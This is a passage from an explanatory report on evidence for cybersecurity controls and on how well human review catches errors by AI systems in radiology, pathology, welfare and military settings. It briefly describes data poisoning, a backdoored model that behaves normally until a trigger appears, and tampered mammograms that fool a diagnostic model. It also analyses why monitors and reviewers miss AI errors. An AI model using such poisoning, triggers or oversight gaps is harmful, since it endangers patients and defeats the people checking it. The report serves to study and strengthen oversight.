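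An organisation can also have a formal security programme and still lack basic protections. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology department, included 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials, the government's basic scheme. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the basic scheme's technical requirements. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest that an organisation with a certified process may still not have installed its patches.

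### Is it the measures or the people?

One result from the ransomware cases also gives reason to be suspicious of the others. Victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of cases, compared with 81% for victims without it. A second check at login has no obvious role in restoring encrypted files. Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations with the measure are better run in general, and that this helps them recover.

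The broker Marsh reports in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) that firms which rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to suffer a material incident. A rehearsal deals with what happens after a break-in, so it's hard to see how it would prevent one directly. Marsh's explanation is that planning encourages good habits and stronger defences elsewhere, but it could equally be that firms with good habits are more likely to plan.

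Statisticians call this confounding, and it can give a good score to a measure that does nothing. Suppose 1,000 well-run firms each have a 2% yearly chance of an incident and 1,000 badly run firms each have an 8% chance. A useless product is bought by 90% of the well-run firms and 30% of the badly run ones. The 1,200 buyers then have 42 incidents (3.5%) and the 800 other firms have 58 (7.25%). The useless product would score 2.07 on Marsh's method, close to the 2.19 for fast patching.

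Patching still stops attacks that depend on the patched flaw, whoever runs the firm. Confounding can also hide a benefit. Financial firms invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more, which makes their defences look weaker than they are. Woods and Seymour argue that a correlation is a reasonable guide when technical knowledge also supports it. That seems right for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish the size. If the hospital group used Marsh's 2.19 to claim that patching more than halves its risk, it would be crediting patching with the effects of everything else that distinguishes fast patchers from other firms.

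Few of the studies were designed to separate cause from correlation, and none randomly assigned organisations to have a measure or go without. Many come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Microsoft and Google, for example, studied login protection on their own users' accounts, and a company is unlikely to publish a finding that its product fails. The industry studies did not go through ordinary academic peer review and often left out details of their methods.

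The reviewers had an interest too. Woods and Seymour both list Coalition as an employer (Woods also works at the University of Edinburgh), and one of their 18 studies is Coalition's own. They nevertheless declared no potential conflict of interest in the article. Removing Coalition's results would probably not change the top of the ranking, since hardening gets its highest score from Marsh, and Gallagher Re and the scanning companies also found that patching speed matters. Woods and Seymour fairly point out in their own defence that the top-ranked measures are mostly routine maintenance and hard to sell as products.

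The evidence is also biased towards measures that are easy to observe. An insurer scanning thousands of firms from outside can detect open ports and old software, but not whether anyone has practised restoring a server. Patching may rank above recovery partly because researchers have studied it more. The review doesn't rank human checks of AI outputs.

### Cyber Essentials and the 98.5% figure

Cyber Essentials, a certificate that the UK government requires for some of its contracts, comes closest to a test of a whole package of security measures. It requires firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and security updates, but not backups.

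These controls are widely said to deal with 98.5% of vulnerabilities, a figure often rounded to 99%. Woods and Seymour explain that it comes from a study of four invented firms, which used 200 vulnerabilities drawn at random from a list of about 10,000. Of these, 137 could have affected the firms, and the controls fully or partly dealt with 135 of those 137, or 98.5%.

That is a share of flaws, and it would equal the share of attacks stopped only if attackers picked flaws at random. Attackers choose which flaws to use, and only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever exploited. If every attacker used one of the two flaws that the controls missed, the controls would stop none of the attacks. The calculation also assumes that firms install patches promptly, though many do not, and it leaves out attackers who trick someone into giving up a password.

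In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started instead from reports on 50 real breaches, obtained from a security company. They reconstructed the 45 that had enough detail and marked each point where a control could have stopped the attacker. The five controls could have stopped most attacks at an early stage. Once an intruder was further inside, the victims often needed other measures as well, including backups, monitoring and staff awareness. Patching was less prominent than in the earlier research. This is better evidence about how attacks unfold, but the findings are still judgements in hindsight that assume each control would have worked. Because every case is a breach, the method can't show how many breaches the controls prevent.

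The official evaluation doesn't settle the question either. DSIT's contractor surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held the certificate and 516 that never had. In the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats. But the second group was about as confident in its own security, and the evaluators suspected overconfidence. Certificate holders also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. If so, a simple comparison overstates the certificate's effect.

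The insurance data look much stronger. The evaluation cites 2022 figures in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC later put the reduction at 92%, using data from the provider of the free insurance included with certification. In October 2024 a minister said the UK government could now prove that the scheme works, and a later government campaign also presented the 92% as proof.

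This doesn't prove that certification reduces incidents. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of the more than five million that could have. Those organisations had chosen to take part or needed the certificate for a contract, and they probably differ from the rest in many ways. The free policy also pays at most £25,000, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, so its claims record may be a poor guide to attacks that shut a hospital group's image archive for nine days.

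Self-selection is less of a problem where a large customer makes certification compulsory. The NCSC describes one supply chain in which incidents fell by around 80% after such a requirement. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many incidents there would have been without the requirement. Companies often tighten security after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

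*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, a 2025 before-and-after study, has the same weakness. All 15 organisations improved after adopting a set of controls, and they handled the remaining incidents faster.

### Has newer evidence changed the ranking?

Hardening still ranks first in Marsh's 2025 figures, followed by security software on devices, monitoring, staff training and response planning. Patching, which ranked second in the review, is missing from the top five, but the drop is smaller than it seems because patching had only tied for fourth in Marsh's 2023 questionnaire data. Its second place owed more to external scans, which show what firms have actually patched.

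Some measures may also be so common that they can't explain why some firms do better than others, even if every firm would be worse off without them. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) describes a shift of this kind in Marsh's data, with firms now differing less in whether they have the basic measures than in how well they run them. Marsh found that each additional 25% of computers covered by detection software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. This supports the review's broader conclusion that how a firm implements a measure matters more than simply having it.

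*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that insurers struggle to tell customers apart precisely by their level of cyber risk. Insurers have a financial reason to get this right, so their difficulty suggests that a few questionnaire answers are not enough to separate safe firms from unsafe ones.

Expert opinion doesn't settle which measures prevent incidents. For *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021) asked 30 security professionals to rate 20 types of control, and a majority rated every one of them effective. When the professionals had to pick the best, no control got more than seven votes. In *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, Indiana University's cybersecurity research centre (CACR) scored measures by how many of three selected sources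 included them. Its top 12 include an isolated copy of recovery data but no general requirement to patch software, although its separate list for industrial equipment has both patching and quarterly tests of backups. The scores show how far the selected sources agree, but not whether the measures prevent incidents.

### What a study of AI systems would need

The outcomes in this research are insurance claims, ransomware, hacked accounts, infected devices and the cost of breaches. They apply well to the server that runs the chest-scan model but poorly to the model itself. If poisoned data made the model miss four times as many diagnoses, the hospital group might have no insurance claim to make, and an insurer's records would show it as a success.

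A study of AI systems would have to count failures directly. Researchers could recruit hospitals that use the same AI system to sort scans and all want the same extra protection, such as monthly accuracy checks with a duty to act on a bad result. They would draw lots to decide which hospitals get it first, so the order wouldn't depend on how well-run a hospital is, and every hospital would eventually get the protection. The researchers would record misses, false alarms, outages, break-ins and any harm to patients.

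Researchers would also need to look equally hard for incidents in hospitals with and without these measures. Hospitals that monitor their systems more closely will discover more problems, so a count of reported incidents could make the protected group look worse. Radiologists who don't know which group a scan belongs to could count the misses.

The sample needed to study ordinary errors is manageable. Researchers would need about 3,200 urgent scans on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 10% to 8%. Four hospital groups of the invented size, two on each side, would supply that many in a year, though differences between hospitals would increase the number needed.

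Attacks are much harder to study. If 10% of hospitals suffered an attack each year and a measure halved that, a study meeting the same standard would need to follow about 430 hospitals with the measure and 430 without it for a year. If the attack rate were 1%, it would need more than 4,600 in each group. For rare attacks, organisations will probably have to rely on staged attacks, in which testers try to poison or deceive a system with and without the protection. These tests can show whether a defence works against a known method, but not how often real attackers will use it.

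## How is human review supposed to stop a bad decision?

In human review, a person is meant to check an AI system's outputs and stop any that are wrong. The studies of insurance claims and breaches did not cover this kind of check. How well it can work depends first on which outputs the person checks, and when.

### What the reviewer gets to see

The strictest form of human review requires a person to approve each action before the system takes it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want this for an AI agent's high-impact actions. The approver can block a wrong action but won't notice when the system fails to propose an action it should have.

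A person reviewing a ranked list can't consider options that the system left out. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a system that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a list of targets. Each target comes with a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst can reject a target or ask for other options, but the estimate of civilian harm comes from the same system that the analyst is supposed to be checking.

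A monitor, by contrast, watches a system that acts by itself and stops it when something looks wrong. Monitors can catch visible errors, such as a factory robot swinging towards a worker, if they react in time, but they will probably miss a wrong score that looks like any other. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, cites a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Engineers install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator can't follow every calculation and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Monitoring is also dull. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

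Reviewing only flagged cases takes less time, because a person reads only the small share that the system picks out. The reviewer can find false alarms but never sees the cases the system wrongly left unflagged. In a variant, the model passes on cases in which its confidence is low. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of a bone-marrow cell that a model rates as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be another type. The label could affect whether a patient is diagnosed with blood cancer, so he wants models to leave such cases to an expert. The expert still won't see the model's confident errors, and Gitau notes that neural networks in medical imaging tend to be overconfident.

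*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more formal version. The model outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one label, the system acts alone, and if it has several, a person chooses. Up to 5% of the sets won't contain the right label, and a person who has to choose from the set can't correct that.

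An auditor checks a sample of decisions afterwards. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests sampling, for example, 10% of decision logs and including both positive and negative outcomes. An audit of only the scans that a system flagged would not reveal the cases it missed. Auditing happens too late to prevent the errors in the sample, but a well-chosen sample lets an organisation estimate how often the system fails.

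Finally, a person can reach an independent judgment before seeing the AI's output. Comparing the two can reveal misses and false alarms, but not errors they share, such as missing a shadow too faint for either to detect. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check independently, with a fixed procedure for settling disagreements.

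### What review would cost the hospital group

So far, the hospital group's radiologists have eventually read every scan. Suppose they fall behind, and the group considers letting the AI close every scan it doesn't flag. Unless a reviewer looks at those scans, nobody will see the 200 misses. All the figures in this example are invented, including the share of misses that each reader catches.

Reviewing only the 6,700 flagged scans, at three minutes each, takes 335 hours a year and finds none of the cases the AI missed. Reviewing all 100,000 takes 5,000 hours, roughly a year's work for three full-time radiologists. A radiologist who catches 80% of the missed cases leaves 40 undetected. If seeing the AI's "clear" makes the radiologist less careful and the catch rate falls to 40%, 120 go undetected.

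Now suppose an attack reduces the share of urgent scans that the AI detects from 90% to 50%, so that it misses 1,000.

| Who reviews what | Misses left in a normal year | Misses left after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A reader checks flagged scans only | 200 | 1,000 |
| A reader checks all scans and catches 80% of misses | 40 | 200 |
| A reader checks all scans and catches 40% of misses | 120 | 600 |

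A reader's attention could slip because, in a normal year, only 200 of the 93,300 unflagged scans are urgent, or about one for every 23 hours of reading. Catching each of these missed urgent scans takes about 29 hours of work at the higher catch rate and 58 at the lower one.

Auditing 10% of the unflagged scans would take about 467 hours. A reader who catches 80% of the misses in that sample would find around 16 a year, which would leave most of the 200 patients unprotected. But after the attack, the reader would find six or seven misses a month instead of one or two, so the group could notice within a month or two that something had changed.

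A second independent reader of the unflagged scans could reduce the 40 remaining misses to eight, if each reader catches 80% and their mistakes are unrelated. If both overlook the same faint findings, the second reader adds thousands of hours of work and all 40 misses remain. This is another common-cause failure, like the stolen password that disables two defences.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of human review to be reducing risk, and derive the conditions for effective review from that purpose. A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it and the person knows which action that is, can carry it out and wants to. In practice, a reviewer therefore needs independent information, time, competence and authority, and the error must be one a person can recognise.

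A radiologist can check the AI's "clear" against the scan, which provides independent information. A judge who receives a defendant's risk score also has the case file, but Sterz and colleagues warn that a high score can anchor the judge's thinking and draw more attention to evidence that fits it. The case file then no longer influences the decision independently of the score.

An organisation can easily cut the time reviewers get without abolishing the review. If the hospital group allowed 30 seconds per scan instead of three minutes, reviewing all 100,000 would take 833 hours instead of 5,000, and the group could still say that a person checks every scan. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sometimes suggested unsafe or incorrect ones. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on oncologists to catch such errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding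 to challenge the system.

The last of these problems, a lack of competence, can affect even people who know their own field well. The EDPS reports that police and judges in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores from a tool they use to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. Reviewers can also lose competence without practice, and Gitau worries that this will happen to pathologists who hand routine cases to an AI.

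Reviewers may have formal authority to override a system but not be free to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Lack of authority may also affect how reviewers see their role. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and a crash.

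Some reviewers have the authority to stop a bad decision but also have a reason not to use it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many staff passed notices on without proper review.

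### Errors that a person can't recognise

How easily a radiologist can recognise an AI's error on a tampered scan depends on how the attacker altered it. Noise too faint to see may make the AI output "clear" while the tumour stays visible. A radiologist who reads the scan independently would see the tumour and notice that the output is wrong.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested a harder case in which the attacker changes the anatomy in the picture. They trained software to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. The altered images fooled a diagnostic model in 251 of the 363 cases it had originally got right (69%). Where the software removed a cancer, it fooled the model in 42 of 44 cases.

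Zhou and colleagues then asked five breast radiologists to say which images in a mixed set were real. The radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Busy radiologists with no reason to suspect tampering would probably do worse. But the images in the study had reduced resolution, and in a clinic a radiologist can often compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones.

A second reader adds little protection against this attack if both readers see the same false picture. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, makes the related point that synthetic images raise the question of whether the evidence is authentic, as well as whether someone has interpreted it correctly. To check that a scan is authentic, a hospital would need something the attacker couldn't alter, such as an untouched copy of the scan.

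Poisoned training data usually doesn't alter the new scan, so a careful radiologist can still notice when the model wrongly marks it clear. But each wrong output looks like an ordinary miss, so the radiologist would probably correct it without suspecting an attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a more targeted attack, in which someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. An auditor would find nothing wrong in a sample that didn't include the trigger.

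Poisoning can also deceive careful reviewers if they check the output against the same corrupted source. For example, if an attacker changes a drug dose in a database that an AI assistant uses, a pharmacist who checks the assistant's answer against that database will see the same wrong dose.

Other outputs cannot be checked when the decision is made. A prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be badly wrong, whether or not someone has attacked the system, but nobody in the courtroom can tell by looking at it.

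### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems from December 2027 at the earliest. Under the current text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to adopt. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

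Where appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

This list covers competence and authority better than the other conditions. Article 14 sets no minimum review time or catch rate, and it doesn't generally require reviewers to form a view before they see the AI's output. It requires the provider only to enable people to stay aware of automation bias. A radiologist who understands the bias well could still catch 40% of the misses instead of 80%.

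The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

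### Does the rule make matters worse?

The best-known criticism of such rules is Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people could provide the oversight expected of them.

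Green argues that human reviewers mostly can't stop bad decisions. In the research he reviews, people follow wrong outputs and override right ones, and explanations often lead them to trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong. Agencies also adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to identify its bad predictions, which Green considers harder than making a prediction from scratch.

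If Green is right, requiring human review makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without making it safer. His main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again. The court allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score unless it changes sentences, and then it has the influence that worried the court.

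Green also argues that oversight rules shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the software vendors and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to put such a system into use.

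Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. They point to cases where operators caught a system's errors, and Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. If review works under some conditions, organisations can try to create those conditions. The EDPS recommends measures such as a maximum workload per shift and the right to halt the whole system without reprisal. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that EU law does too little to address the quality of oversight and to integrate overseers into an organisation's governance.

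Green would also keep human review. He proposes that a government agency explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show through experiments that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan. The EDPS takes a similar view, advising against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

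There is still disagreement over whether an organisation should have to prove, before it deploys the system, that its reviewers catch errors. Green argues that it should, and for critical decisions this seems right. The hospital group could adopt every measure on the EDPS's list and still not know whether its readers would leave 40 misses or 120, and the case for closing unflagged scans depends on that number.

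Another reply to Green is that someone who is refused a benefit or kept in jail has good reason to want an explanation from a person who can change the decision, even if that person is no more accurate on average than the algorithm. An appeal can also bring in information that the algorithm never had, such as a payslip or a doctor's letter.

Green objects that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal, and that the remedy may be slow and comes after the harm. Appeals also reveal only some kinds of error. A claimant wrongly paid money probably won't complain, and a patient whose urgent scan the AI closed doesn't know there is anything to appeal.

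Making someone accountable is harder than creating an appeal procedure. According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to affect it, enough knowledge of the situation and control over their own actions. Naming a reviewer on a form provides none of these. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a specific person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force, but they also say that such recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. Unless that person gets enough time and a separate source of intelligence, the rule could merely provide someone to blame, as in Detroit.

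The White House budget office requires a signature for high-impact AI in US federal agencies. This requirement addresses more of Green's complaint, because the person who signs is the one who accepts the risk of using the system at all.

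## How often do reviewers catch an AI system's errors?

The hospital group couldn't decide whether to close unflagged scans because it didn't know what share of the AI's misses its readers would catch. Researchers have measured how people in radiology, pathology and military target identification respond to wrong advice from an AI system, or from what they believe is one. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating in a fifth of the cases where the advice was wrong. In another, military cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of such cases. The results differ partly because the people and tasks differed, and partly because the researchers counted different things.

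### Radiologists with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

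| Readers | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers staged the advice, so the result doesn't depend on the age of the AI. A newer model would give wrong advice less often, but the experiment gives no reason to think that radiologists would be better at catching its remaining errors.

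The table's gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers is the difference between their scores with right advice and with wrong advice. It doesn't show how much wrong advice alone lowered their scores, because the published figures don't include what the same readers would have scored without advice. If they would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right advice added about 20 points and wrong advice took away about 40.

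A wrong category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the advice when it suggested too high a category, which generally means more suspicion and could send healthy women for further tests. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study. There were only five of them, so the 45.5% is a rough figure.

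*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on doctors' diagnoses, describes an eye-tracking study that, unlike the staged experiment, also tested readers without AI. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The absence of a prompt apparently made them less likely to find a cancer they could otherwise have seen.

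This is close to the fall from 80% to 40% in the hospital group's invented example. If its readers performed like those in the study, they would fail to catch 122 of the AI's 200 yearly misses instead of 58. The study is small, though, and its images were deliberately chosen to include many AI errors.

False alarms can mislead readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 readings with the AI and 18 without it, and very experienced readers in 19 both times. Thirty readings per group are too few to establish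 that experts are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment clearly weren't.

### Pathologists who changed a right answer

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used advice from a real AI model, which made its own mistakes. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with the model's estimate on screen. In each round, the experts made half of their estimates with a ten-second countdown.

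Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the level needed for one kind of DNA sequencing, as the true value. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right when working alone followed the model and got it wrong. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed the model and got it right.

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many in which the AI was right. The rate would be higher if it counted only the cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had started out right. But the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. An expert could cross the threshold without any help by estimating 27% one day and 24% two weeks later, and the study had no group that repeated the task unaided.

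Even so, the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. A hospital that measured only the mean error would conclude that the model was helping and would miss the 38 right answers that became wrong.

There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the mean error in them was larger under time pressure, at 28 points compared with 19. Rosbach and colleagues estimated that, without time pressure, the experts gave a weight of 0.41 to the AI's number and 0.57 to their own earlier estimate. With time pressure, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this pull towards a number that a person has been shown. It happened whether or not the AI's number was better than the expert's own.

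Seven per cent is in line with earlier work. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review in which 6% to 11% of decisions in other medical fields went from right to wrong after faulty computer advice. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice from a decision-support system raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

### Cadets, the public and enemy aircraft

In the largest experiment on national security decisions, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who later did the same task, with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

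Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by the shape of its wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds to look. They then received a recommendation from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

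Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds (143 of 1,592), and cadets did so in 3.9% (20 of 516). These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets, after statistical adjustment for differences between the groups. Even these figures probably understate how likely people were to give up a right answer, because some participants had chosen the wrong one before seeing the advice.

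The cadets' advantage may not come from their training. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the public got 52% right, close to chance, while the cadets got 77%. Someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still only about 40% of the public's. But neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would be misled, so it remains unclear what protected the cadets. The cadets were also student volunteers, not serving officers, and took the test three years later than the public.

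The cadets responded more sensibly to information about the adviser's testing than the young, educated part of the public sample did. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The young, educated group changed theirs about equally often (11.7% and 11.4%), although the full sample of 9,000 did switch more often for a well-tested adviser. Horowitz and Kahn also found that automation bias follows a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know, so the bias doesn't simply fall as people learn about AI.

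Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In their own experiment they report aversion in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, but these figures are probably much too high. They say they analysed only rounds in which the advice contradicted a participant's first answer. But 702 people each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds, almost exactly the 1,592 analysed. The same calculation for the cadets gives 519 rounds, compared with 516 analysed. The analysis therefore seems to cover nearly every round with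 AI advice, including those in which a participant was already right, received advice that agreed and had no reason to switch.

### Trials in which AI helped

In the largest trial, AI did not make screening worse, even though people readily follow wrong advice. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every examination. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*.

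The radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and Sánchez reports that the number of readings fell by 44%. The worry was that the single reader would trust the AI and miss cancers that a second radiologist would have caught. Such cancers tend to appear later as interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

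*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI was not substantially worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

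This is much stronger evidence than any of the reader experiments, because the patients were real and the radiologists' decisions affected their care. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers therefore wouldn't have been diagnosed within the follow-up period without AI. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, and others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it is unclear how many were of each kind.

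MASAI also didn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. It tested a whole procedure, in which a radiologist still read every examination. The hospital group could cite it to support replacing a second reader with AI, but not to support closing scans that nobody has read.

Results from colonoscopy are similar. One trial with 685 patients tested software that marks possible growths on the live video. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and in 40.4% when they did not. A doctor can check such a mark by looking at the spot.

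Sánchez also describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half with the language model GPT-4 and half without it. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now several generations old, but it was better than the physicians at this task, and they gained almost nothing from using it. Nobody tested why, but the physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impression.

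*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments to test whether people working with AI did better than the better of the two alone. On average they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of results from the better one alone. Combining the two improved performance where people were better than the AI and worsened it where the AI was better.

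*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work using AI agents that find the studies, extract the results and pool them with little human involvement, so its findings need checking like any other AI output. In experiments that also tested AI alone, the gap was 0.35 standard deviations. The plausible ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the difference between them isn't good evidence that the combinations have become worse.

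These averages don't contradict MASAI, because the Swedish trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it and had no group in which AI worked alone. People using AI can easily be more accurate than people working without it and still be less accurate than the AI alone. The finding by Vaccaro and colleagues is a bigger problem for human review as a safeguard, and it supports Green's objection. When an AI system is more accurate than the staff who check it, reviewers will, on average, introduce more errors than they correct. An organisation might still want reviewers if the few errors they catch are the most harmful, but average accuracy can't show whether they are.

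### Why the results differ so much

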